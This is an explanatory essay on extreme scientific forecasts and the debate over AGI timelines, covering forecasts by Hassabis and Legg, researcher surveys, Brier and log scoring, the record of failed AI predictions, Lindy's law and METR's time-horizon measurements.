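# Extreme forecasts in science and the debate over AI timelines

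## What an extreme forecast is and how forecasts are scored

An extreme forecast gives a high probability to something that most experts in the field think is very unlikely to happen by the stated date. Scientists have published such forecasts in many fields, often by assuming that a quantity will keep growing steadily. The best-known examples today concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Several heads of leading AI companies expect AGI within a few years, whereas AI researchers who answered a large survey in 2023 put it decades away. Weighing these forecasts requires judging how often extreme forecasts come true and how much other experts' disagreement should count against them.

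Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. "It's soon," he told *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2026. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes his proposed "Einstein Test" for AGI, which would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. His date moved closer during 2026. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, reports that he said in April that AGI was very likely within five years, and in June that it would take three to five, give or take one. Other outlets quote different figures from early in the year, so the exact path of his forecast is in dispute.

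On November 25, 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He had explained the term in a December 2025 podcast interview, which The Decoder summarised in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers everything human minds can do, including rare feats such as devising new scientific theories, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. He would accept a system as minimal AGI if it passed a broad suite of ordinary human tasks and teams of people with full access to its workings then failed to find a weak point after months of searching.

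Legg told TIME in 2023 that he first settled on his date of 2028 more than two decades earlier, when he was a software engineer and had just read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In a 2011 interview he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, provided no catastrophe halted progress.

Legg has become more confident, although his date has not changed. Each year without AGI eliminates some of the original forecast's probability. If the 40 percentage points between 2018 and 2028 are spread evenly over those ten years, 38 points of the 2011 forecast had been ruled out by the end of 2025. Of the remaining 62, only 12 fell before the end of 2028, so the 2011 forecast alone would have implied about a 19% chance of AGI by 2028. In December 2025 Legg still said 50%. Part of the difference may arise because minimal AGI is a lower bar than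 the definition in TIME's profile, the ability to do practically any cognitive task a human can do.

### Which AGI, and extreme to whom

The same person can give quite different dates for AGI depending on how it is defined. In September 2026 Hassabis, Legg and the Google executive James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that their opening essay defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. This is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal one. Legg also said that month that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. His December 2025 figures put full AGI between about the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis's window ends in 2029, so his forecast for this harder target is bolder than Legg's.

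Researchers outside DeepMind use still other definitions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the think tank RAND, define AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* sets a measurable standard, matching the range and level of cognitive skill of a well-educated adult. The 2023 survey asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, and separately about the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to use the machines.

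| Target | What it requires | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | The cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 65% before 2028 |
| AGI (Hassabis) | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 |
| High-level machine intelligence (2023 survey) | Better than people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Full automation of labour (2023 survey) | Machines able to do all work, and in use | 50% by 2116 |

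*Futures of Intelligence* (2026) gives the survey's 10% and 50% dates and puts the number of respondents at 1,714. Compared with those dates, Legg's 65% looks extreme, or close to it. Some of the gap comes from definitions, because he is forecasting something easier. The survey is also an unreliable basis for comparison. Its median for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey a year before, and Sarma and colleagues note that the wording of the question alone can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. Two of the survey's answers can hardly both be right. The researchers gave machines a 10% chance of beating people at every task by 2027 but, as 80,000 Hours reports in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, gave AI a median chance of only 5% of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

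Whether a forecast is extreme also depends on whom one counts as a peer. According to *Futures of Intelligence*, the community's date for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, a website where volunteers post and update probabilities, was February 2028, which is near Legg's. A panel of 43 superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave AGI a 12% chance by 2043. Dates within a few years are common among the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years.

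The consensus can also change while a forecast stays the same. Legg told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, used to think his 2028 date was "pretty crazy". In 2023 both changed their minds and predicted human-level AI in five to twenty years, while Legg kept the same date.

An extreme probability is one close to 0 or 1, and a forecast can be far from the consensus without being extreme in this sense. Legg's 65% is a moderate probability. A sceptic who put the chance of AGI before 2035 at one in 100,000 would be stating a far more extreme one, and would need correspondingly strong grounds for it. An extreme probability can also agree with the consensus. For example, nearly everyone would give 99.99% to the sun rising tomorrow.

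A forecast can also be extreme in its consequences. In a conversation published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis has said that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster. The size of the impact affects how much preparation AGI deserves even if it is unlikely, just as a city may plan for an earthquake it does not expect this decade, but it has little bearing on when AGI will arrive. People still tend to treat a forecast as less probable because its subject sounds enormous.

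### Past cases and past trends

A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases. If the 8:05 train ran late on 12 of the last 100 mornings, the base rate of lateness is 12%. The set of cases is called the reference class, and the forecaster has to choose it. On a snowy day, a commuter may count only the snowy mornings, find that the train ran late on 4 out of 10 of them, and expect a 40% chance of lateness. The snowy mornings resemble today more closely, but there are far fewer of them. This trade-off has no general solution, and it is severe for AGI, which has no past cases. Forecasters have to use a class of other events, such as earlier predictions of AGI or earlier claims that a technology would transform the economy, and their choice largely determines the forecast.

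Taking the outside view means judging a case by its reference class, while taking the inside view means reasoning from the details of the case. A doctoral student who adds up the weeks left for each chapter and concludes she will finish by June is taking the inside view. If she instead asks how long the last twenty students in her department took after reaching the same stage, she is taking the outside view. She will probably get a later date, because her own plan leaves out delays she cannot foresee.

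Trend extrapolation is forecasting by assuming that a measured quantity will keep changing at its past rate. A ten-year-old who is 138 centimetres tall and has grown 6 centimetres a year will probably be about 144 centimetres tall at eleven. The same rule wrongly predicts that she will be 258 centimetres tall at thirty, because she will stop growing long before then. Like the outside view, extrapolation uses past data, but the data come from the case itself. The forecaster still needs some reason to think that the process behind the trend will continue for the whole forecast period.

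For AI, forecasters most often extrapolate the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. Length is measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task, not by how long the AI takes. For example, a model that succeeds at 90% of the tasks that take a person ten minutes, 50% of those that take an hour and 10% of those that take a day has a time horizon of one hour. Requiring a higher success rate, such as 80%, gives a shorter horizon for the same model. The evaluator METR has found that time horizons on mostly software tasks double every few months. To turn that trend into an AGI date, forecasters must also assume how long a horizon, and on what tasks, would amount to AGI.

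### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she says 30%, on about 80% of the days for which she says 80%, and so on. Calibration alone is a weak test, because a forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. In a town where it rains on one day in five, a forecaster who says 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated. Suppose another forecaster says 60% on 20 days out of 100 and 10% on the other 80, and it rains on 12 of the 20 and 8 of the 80. She is just as well calibrated, and people can use her forecasts to decide whether to carry an umbrella.

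The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Over those 100 days, the man averages 0.16 and the woman 0.12. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and lower is again better. If two people give 5% and 40% to the same event, they score as follows.

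| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. With the Brier score, someone who believes the probability is *q* and states *p* expects a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². The slope with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), which is zero only at *p* = *q*, so stating a probability above or below *q* makes the expected score worse.

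The two rules differ most near 0 and 1. If an event happens, forecasters who gave it 1% and 0.1% get nearly equal Brier scores of 0.980 and 0.998, since no Brier score can exceed 1. Their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecaster who gave it 0% gets an infinite one. The log score therefore suits disputes in which someone claims near certainty. The difference between two people's log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the outcome was under one person's forecast than under the other's. If the event in the table happens, the ratio is 8 to 1 in favour of the person who said 40%, but if it does not, the ratio is only about 1.6 to 1 in favour of the person who said 5%.

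A single outcome is weak evidence of skill. If the true chance of the event is 40%, the second person is exactly right, but the event still fails to happen six times in ten, and the person who said 5% then gets the better score. Luck matters less with more events. If one person says 5% and the other says 40% for each of ten separate events, and the true chance of each is 40%, the one who says 5% gets the better Brier score only if two or fewer of the events happen, which has a probability of about 17%. That probability falls below 2% with thirty events and to about one in ten thousand with a hundred.

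That arithmetic assumes the events are independent, but the outcomes of questions about AI usually are not. If progress speeds up, dozens of forecasts of fast progress come true together, and a forecaster who was right about one thing gets credit for it dozens of times.

Forecasts of AGI are harder still to score. Hassabis attached no probability to his two to three years, so neither rule applies to his forecast. Legg's 65% will get a Brier score of 0.1225 if minimal AGI arrives before 2028 and 0.4225 if it does not, but his own test calls for months of searching for weak points, and people may still be arguing about the result well after the date has passed. Even a clear result would be only one outcome, which is little evidence of forecasting skill. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The usual remedy is to score people on many questions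 that resolve sooner, as forecasting tournaments do, and hope that skill on those carries over to AGI.

People who consider how to treat extreme forecasts tend to take one of three positions. Some presume that an extreme forecast is wrong, because most have been, and want unusually strong evidence before they give it much weight. Others expect a quantity that has grown steadily for years to keep growing until somebody can name what will stop it, and they give little weight to experts who merely find the result absurd. A third group judges the forecaster rather than the argument, and trusts forecasters whose earlier predictions other people have scored. The historical record can at least partly settle some of their disagreements, such as how often trends have lasted as long as the forecasts needed them to, and whether critics have picked out the forecasts that failed or attacked sound ones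 just as readily. The three groups also disagree about whose AI forecasts have come closest so far, and about whether concern for reputation pushes scientists towards bold claims or towards herding, which means moving a public forecast away from one's private belief and towards the consensus.

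## The case for presuming that extreme forecasts are wrong

In the autumn of 2026 a psychologist, a science writer and several computer scientists published reasons for giving little weight to forecasts that AI will soon transform human life or end it. Together they argue that predictions about AI that name a date have a poor record, that numbers and simulations make guesses look like measurements, that forecasters have a stake in their forecasts, and that even a technology that works takes a long time to change an economy.

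Much of this writing concerns human extinction. Forecasts of extinction are bolder than forecasts of early AGI, because they usually require AGI to arrive and then escape human control. Someone could accept Legg's 65% forecast for minimal AGI and still reject forecasts of extinction. The arguments about records, numbers and motives, if sound, would also count against forecasts of early AGI.

### The record of dated predictions

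People have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and none of the predictions whose dates have passed came true. Nobody has shown that today's forecasters have a better method. Sceptics conclude that a new date deserves little confidence, however eminent the forecaster. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, applies this to Nobel laureates too. His example is Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so, which he thinks exasperates people who actually develop drugs.

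The best-known failed forecasts about AI come from the field's founders. Muehlhauser (2016), working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found the original texts of many early predictions and read them in context. The predictions below come from Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two pioneers of AI, and the mathematician I. J. Good.

| Year | Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
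| 1957 | Simon | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| 1960 | Simon | By 1980, machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | No such machine by 1980 |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" | Not before Minsky died in 2016 |
| 1962 | Good | Machines will set off an explosive development in science, at a guess in 1978 | Did not happen |
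| 1965 | Good | A machine far beyond any human intellect is more likely than not before the century ends | Did not happen |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | Unsolved thirty years later |

Some of the most quoted predictions are weaker evidence than they look. Simon's 1960 prediction comes from a passage about how people and machines would divide up work. He expected people to keep an advantage in jobs involving rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face service, so he may not have had human-level AI in mind. In a 1970 *Life* magazine article, the journalist Brad Darrach attributed a bolder prediction to Minsky, quoting him as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also got Alan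 Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and claimed that a robot that could barely manage a straight corridor could potentially roam the Moon for months.

The founders did not speak for the whole field either. In 1972 a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would reach the intelligence of an adult human. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. The largest group was right, but about three in five expected human-level intelligence by 2022. Most were therefore still too optimistic, though much less so than Simon or Good.

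Muehlhauser concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that most researchers then became more cautious. He found only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Funding for AI grew again in the early 1980s, but mainly for expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. At a 1984 panel, senior researchers warned that inflated expectations could cause an "AI winter".

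This history weakens the argument from past false alarms, because it provides something closer to two separate trials, not the many that seventy years of steady false alarms would provide. Muehlhauser describes a burst of optimism among a few founders who shared the same ideas, and a circle of futurists who began exchanging forecasts on mailing lists in the 1990s.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt at a systematic count. It draws on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the middle of a range, the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group. He and Sotala compared the 62 predictions by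 experts with the 33 by journalists, writers and amateurs.

Experts' dates for AI commonly differed by fifty years. Experts also favoured dates about twenty years away. Of their 62 predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and so did 13 of the 33 predictions by others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. One explanation is that a date twenty years off lets researchers make their work seem important without the risk of being proved wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala rejected the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

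Armstrong and Sotala themselves called the preference for 16 to 25 years weak evidence. With only 33 non-experts, the comparison could easily miss a real difference of ten percentage points between the groups, so these figures cannot show that expertise is worthless. The sample was also narrow. Muehlhauser examined a later version of the collection, restricted to individual forecasts, and found that about 70% of them came from the earliest AI scientists, the 1990s futurists, or a series of interviews that one blogger conducted in 2011 and 2012. People from a different social circle might have collected quite different forecasts. Most of the predictions also could not yet be judged, since someone who in 2012 expected AI in 16 to 25 years was predicting it for between 2028 and 2037.

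### Which failures people count

A list of AGI predictions cannot include a success until AGI arrives. If it arrives in 2029, a tally made in 2028 will contain only failures, including forecasts that missed by a year.

The way people compile such lists can make the tally look even worse. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, has categories for failed and open predictions but none for those that came true. It dates Simon's 1960 prediction to 1965 and attributes to Minsky the *Life* quotation he denied. It also lists as failed Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, because the number of practising radiologists in the United States has grown. That growth is evidence against Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, but it does not show whether software reads scans better than they do.

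Failed dismissals get less attention. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube published a book arguing that computers could not translate between languages because translation needs intuition, but computers now translate routinely. Other critics of that decade did much better. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a 1965 report for RAND that Muehlhauser judged largely correct about the limits of the methods then in use, but AI researchers barely responded to it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, doubted that the computers of 1961 were the right kind of machine for recognising patterns or exercising judgement. Muehlhauser thought he might well have believed Simon and Minsky after 15 hours of study, spent mostly with optimists, but would probably have sided with Shannon after 40.

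Recent sceptics have made failed predictions of their own. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) collects several by the psychologist Steven Pinker. Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger who helped to write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of fast AI progress published in 2025. In 2022 he and Pinker disagreed about GPT-3, a language model that struggled with questions such as how many trophies are on a table when someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such errors. Pinker did not, but the next generation, GPT-4, could answer the trophy question. Aaronson (2022) recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker had been more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. In 2023 Pinker said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

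The reference class is also open to dispute. People defined the class "predictions of human-level AI" after its members had failed. Someone could equally choose "predictions that a computer will match people at a particular skill", which includes Simon's prediction of a computer chess champion. That prediction came true, but it took forty years instead of ten. If Hassabis were too optimistic by the same factor, his two to three years would become eight to twelve, and AGI would arrive between 2034 and 2038. One chess prediction is a poor basis for a correction, but forecasts that consistently come true late would imply something very different about AGI than forecasts that never come true.

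The sceptics have a good reply that does not depend on the tally. Armstrong and Sotala drew on psychological research which found that experts judge well on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and badly on unusual ones where feedback comes late or never. Predicting AGI is a unique task, and almost nobody who has tried it has had useful feedback. This is as much a reason to doubt forecasters in 2026 as it was to doubt Simon.

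They also distinguished progress that comes from steady work from progress that needs a new insight. People can estimate how long steady work will take reasonably well, as when a studio sets a release date for a video game, but nobody knows when an insight will come. Anyone who predicts AGI from steadily growing computing power therefore has to show that no new insight is needed.

However, this reply supports wide uncertainty more than a presumption that early dates are wrong. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should greatly increase their uncertainty about any AI date. For someone whose best guess is 2047, greater uncertainty usually means a higher probability both that AGI arrives by 2030 and that it does not arrive this century.

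Sceptics can also point out that Pinker's mistakes concerned particular models, whereas everyone who has predicted that AGI would not arrive by a given date has been right so far. But that record was bound to be perfect until AGI arrived, so it is no better evidence of skill than the optimists' unbroken failures are of incompetence.

### Numbers and simulations

The computer scientist Ben Recht, of the University of California, Berkeley, argues that charts, numbers and simulations give a forecast an "illusory objectivity" (*The Doom Franchise*, 2026, written for a graduate seminar on forecasting). The inputs to forecasts about AI are the judgements and hopes of people in the industry. Running them through a model makes the forecast more persuasive, but it does not turn them into evidence or make the forecast more likely to be right. Recht sees the same pattern in *The Limits to Growth*, a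 1970s warning about overpopulation based on a computer model.

His objection is partly political and draws on two scholars of science policy. He takes Sheila Jasanoff's idea that quantified forecasts turn a decision into a technical matter and shut out the people it affects. He also takes Daniel Sarewitz's claim that more research seldom settles a political dispute, since each new result gives both sides more to argue about. Neither point bears directly on whether a given forecast is true.

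Ball made a similar complaint after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was more than 10%. Ball thought the figure seemed "plucked out of thin air" and objected that nobody had asked how Hubinger reached it. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) mocked the habit of making up a number when there are too many considerations to keep in mind. Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points", as quoted by Robbins (2026) in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*.

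A made-up probability can still be useful, because other people can check it against events. The Brier score works the same way whether a forecaster used a supercomputer or a hunch, while someone who says only that AI "might" be dangerous can never be shown to be wrong. This defence works better for forecasts of AGI dates, and of the smaller steps on the way to AGI, than for forecasts of extinction, since nobody would be left to score a correct one. Pinker (2026) seems to want forecasts that can be checked, since in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* he declined a public debate and suggested bets on verifiable predictions instead.

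Detailed scenarios can also seem more likely than they are, because vivid details make a story easier to believe while each added detail makes it less probable. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with one of the endings of *AI 2027*, in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. In a 2023 comment reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker had already complained that such arguments pile one dubious assumption on another. A story with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has about a 33% chance of coming true, and with ten such steps the chance is about 11%.

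But the probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the routes to it, and a single story covers only one route. Alexander's own argument is much shorter than *AI 2027*, the scenario he helped to write: each generation of AI has been more capable than the last, and nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just below human level. That argument has few steps if the conclusion is AGI and more if it is extinction. It also gives no date. *AI 2027* named 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI when it was published, but its median forecasts were somewhat later. Pinker pointed out in November 2026 that 2027 was about six weeks away. Because the medians were later, a 2027 without AGI would count against the forecast without refuting it.

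Recht's final argument makes early AGI more plausible. He says that *AI 2027* distils what engineers and executives say they want to build, and calls such scenarios "design documents, not forecasts". He adds that companies are spending trillions of dollars to carry out these plans. If a construction firm says its bridge will open in 2028, people should allow for delays but still give the date more weight than a passer-by's guess. Recht gives a good reason to stop treating such scenarios as neutral predictions, but not a reason to think AGI is far away.

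### The forecasters' stake

Ball thinks that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable judges of it. The argument is that people who build AI gain money, attention and influence when others believe it is powerful, and that people tend to believe what benefits them. Their forecasts would then lean towards early and dramatic change even if they were all sincere. Ball accepts the sincerity of both Hubinger and Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic employee whose public warning started the dispute in September.

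In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that people without such a stake are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. He adds that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.

This is a strong reply to the theory that the warnings are a marketing trick, but Ball does not hold that theory. The reply is less relevant to the dates people forecast. The heads of AI companies expect AGI much sooner than most of the researchers surveyed in 2023 did, and either self-interest or access to unreleased models could explain that gap.

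### From capability to economic change

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually even if it keeps improving quickly. They reason that a technology changes an economy only as people and organisations rearrange their work around it, and that better technology does little to speed this up. On this view, forecasts of sudden transformation are wrong even if the forecasts of AI's capabilities are right.

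"Normal technology" here includes electricity and the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also warned that readers who had adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. By the same logic, an impressive new model is not evidence against their view, because the relevant evidence is how quickly businesses, hospitals and governments change what they do.

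In November 2026 the two men and a colleague announced a research organisation to study these bottlenecks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a transformative technology, and say that the pace of its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast capabilities improve. They disagree with people who expect superintelligence to overcome such limits, including AI executives who predict a century's progress in a few years.

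This argument is a strong reason to doubt Hassabis's comparison of AGI with a larger and much faster Industrial Revolution, but not to doubt his or Legg's date for AGI. Many AI researchers seem to distinguish between the arrival of AGI and its effects on the economy. In the 2023 survey, they put full automation of labour 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, although the wording of the questions probably explains some of the gap.

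The argument is weakest where AI companies use AI to build better AI. There the developer and the user are the same organisation, so fewer outside institutions can slow things down. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) accepted that his framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors, breaks the pattern. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

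## The case for trusting a trend until something breaks it

People who trust trends give more weight to measurements of current AI than to the record of old predictions. Scott Alexander defends trend extrapolation in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He responds to the popular objection to AI forecasts that exponential growth always levels off eventually.

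### Growth that levels off

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. A sigmoid, or S-curve, starts out this way and then flattens as it nears a limit. The total number of cases in an epidemic follows this shape, because the disease spreads quickly while almost everyone is susceptible and then runs out of people to infect. Technologies can flatten too. Engineers raised the airspeed record through several generations of engine, replacing each type as it neared its limits. The last type reached about 3,500 kilometres per hour, and the record still stands because nobody has had enough reason to pay for anything faster. AI progress might also flatten, perhaps well below AGI.

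Alexander accepts that every exponential ends, but argues that the shape of an S-curve doesn't show when the growth will end and that forecasters often guess too early. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates in some countries would soon level off, but they kept falling at the same pace. Successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook* predicted slower growth in solar power, which kept growing as fast as before. In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's measurements of AI and forecast a slowdown, but the next model released beat the forecast.

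Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so his list has the same fault as a list of failed AGI predictions. People can also make the opposite mistake of trusting a trend for too long. A 1960 forecast extrapolated two thousand years of accelerating population growth and had the population reaching infinity in November 2026, but growth began to slow within about a decade. To learn which mistake is more common, we would need to count both the trends that held and the trends that broke.

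The mathematics of S-curves also gives the sceptics some support. On the logistic curve, the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the limit already reached. A quantity at 1% of its limit grows only 1% more slowly than a true exponential, too little to see in noisy data. Yet if that quantity is growing tenfold a year, it will reach half its limit in two years. Steady growth so far is therefore weak evidence that the limit is far away. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it does not fit a logistic curve to its data, partly because it has seen no slowdown and partly because tiny changes in the early data would produce very different limits.

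### Alexander's challenge

According to Alexander, anyone who claims that AI will never reach some worrying level has two options. They can model the causes of progress, as an epidemiologist models an outbreak using how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. For AI, this means estimating how quickly companies can build data centres and improve their algorithms, and explaining why the answer differs from those of existing models. Or they can admit that they do not understand the process, and then they need a default assumption about how long such trends last.

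Alexander's argument is a fair challenge to someone whose whole case is that exponentials end. It is less of a problem for someone who doubts that the measured trend leads to AGI, since they can accept that the trend will continue. The argument also puts the burden of proof on people who say AI will never reach a given level. But someone who says AI will reach AGI by 2029 has a claim to defend too, and must justify both the trend and the level at which it would amount to AGI.

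### Lindy's law

Alexander's default is Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has lasted *T* years, the probability that it lasts at least *t* more is

*T* / (*T* + *t*).

The formula follows from assuming that the observer comes across the trend at a random moment in its life. If the trend will last *L* years, the share that has already passed, *T*/*L*, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least *t* more years if *L* is at least *T* + *t*, or equivalently if the share already passed is at most *T*/(*T* + *t*). Since all shares are equally likely, the probability of this is *T*/(*T* + *t*).

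In Alexander's example, a walker who knows nothing about geysers passes one with a sign that gives the time since it last erupted. If it erupted ten minutes ago, the formula gives an 86% chance of another eruption within the next hour. If it erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 880 million. When *t* equals *T*, the chance is one half, so the median remaining life is the same as the age so far. Alexander describes this as how long a trend lasts "on average", but the mean is infinite, because the formula leaves a small chance of extremely long survival.

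Alexander gives a 22% chance that the AI trend ends within two years. This implies that the trend is about seven years old, since 2/(7 + 2) is 22%, which fits his remark that most people date the era of rapid scaling from 2019. By the same formula, the chance of a break within three years, the far end of Hassabis's range for AGI, is 30%.

Lindy's law thus gives a trend good odds of lasting a short period, but a forecast of AGI also depends on how much progress AGI requires. Legg's 65% for minimal AGI before 2028 requires the trend to last about another 13 months, which the formula gives an 87% chance. If a break in the trend would rule out minimal AGI by that date, his forecast also implies a 75% chance that 13 more months of the same progress will be enough, and Lindy's law can't be used to estimate that.

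The result also depends on the start date chosen for the trend. Counting from OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018 gives a 20% chance of a break within two years. But Alexander's rule is to count from the last time the trend changed, and AI systems began improving faster on METR's tasks in about 2024. Counting from then makes the trend two years old and raises the chance to 50%. A break here means any change in the trend, including a further speed-up.

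The formula fails when the observer has not arrived at a random moment. Wedding guests see a marriage that is ten minutes old, but they should not expect an even chance that it will end in the next ten minutes, because they are there to see it begin. The formula can also overestimate how long a trend will last. If people notice a trend mostly when its growth is spectacular, they may tend to notice it near its end, and the formula will make them too confident that it will continue.

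Lindy's law also fails when the observer knows something about how long such things last. For a woman of 90, the formula gives an even chance of reaching 180. Forecasters know much less about how long AI trends last than about how long people live, but they do know something about chips, electricity and money. Alexander offers the law only to people who treat AI as a complete mystery, and he admits he does not know what its assumed distribution would mean for AI.

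### METR's time-horizon trend

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, called METR's time horizons "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR measures them by paying skilled professionals to complete software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, giving the same tasks to an AI model, and fitting a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people took.

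In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about one hour. In November 2026, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is about three and a half eight-hour days, not the working week some news reports described. Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months is one doubling every 4.2 months. A recent speed-up or a change in the tasks could explain the difference between 4.2 and 3.6.

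METR has changed the tasks because the best models could do most of the old ones. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. That was still too few, and by May METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, but the human times for the new set are mostly estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The 27-hour reading is therefore not strictly comparable with the one-hour reading of March 2025.

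Horizon estimates are uncertain even when they use the same set of tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In a note that month, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in how long the tasks take humans could cut the top models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a cut as small as zero or as large as 60%.

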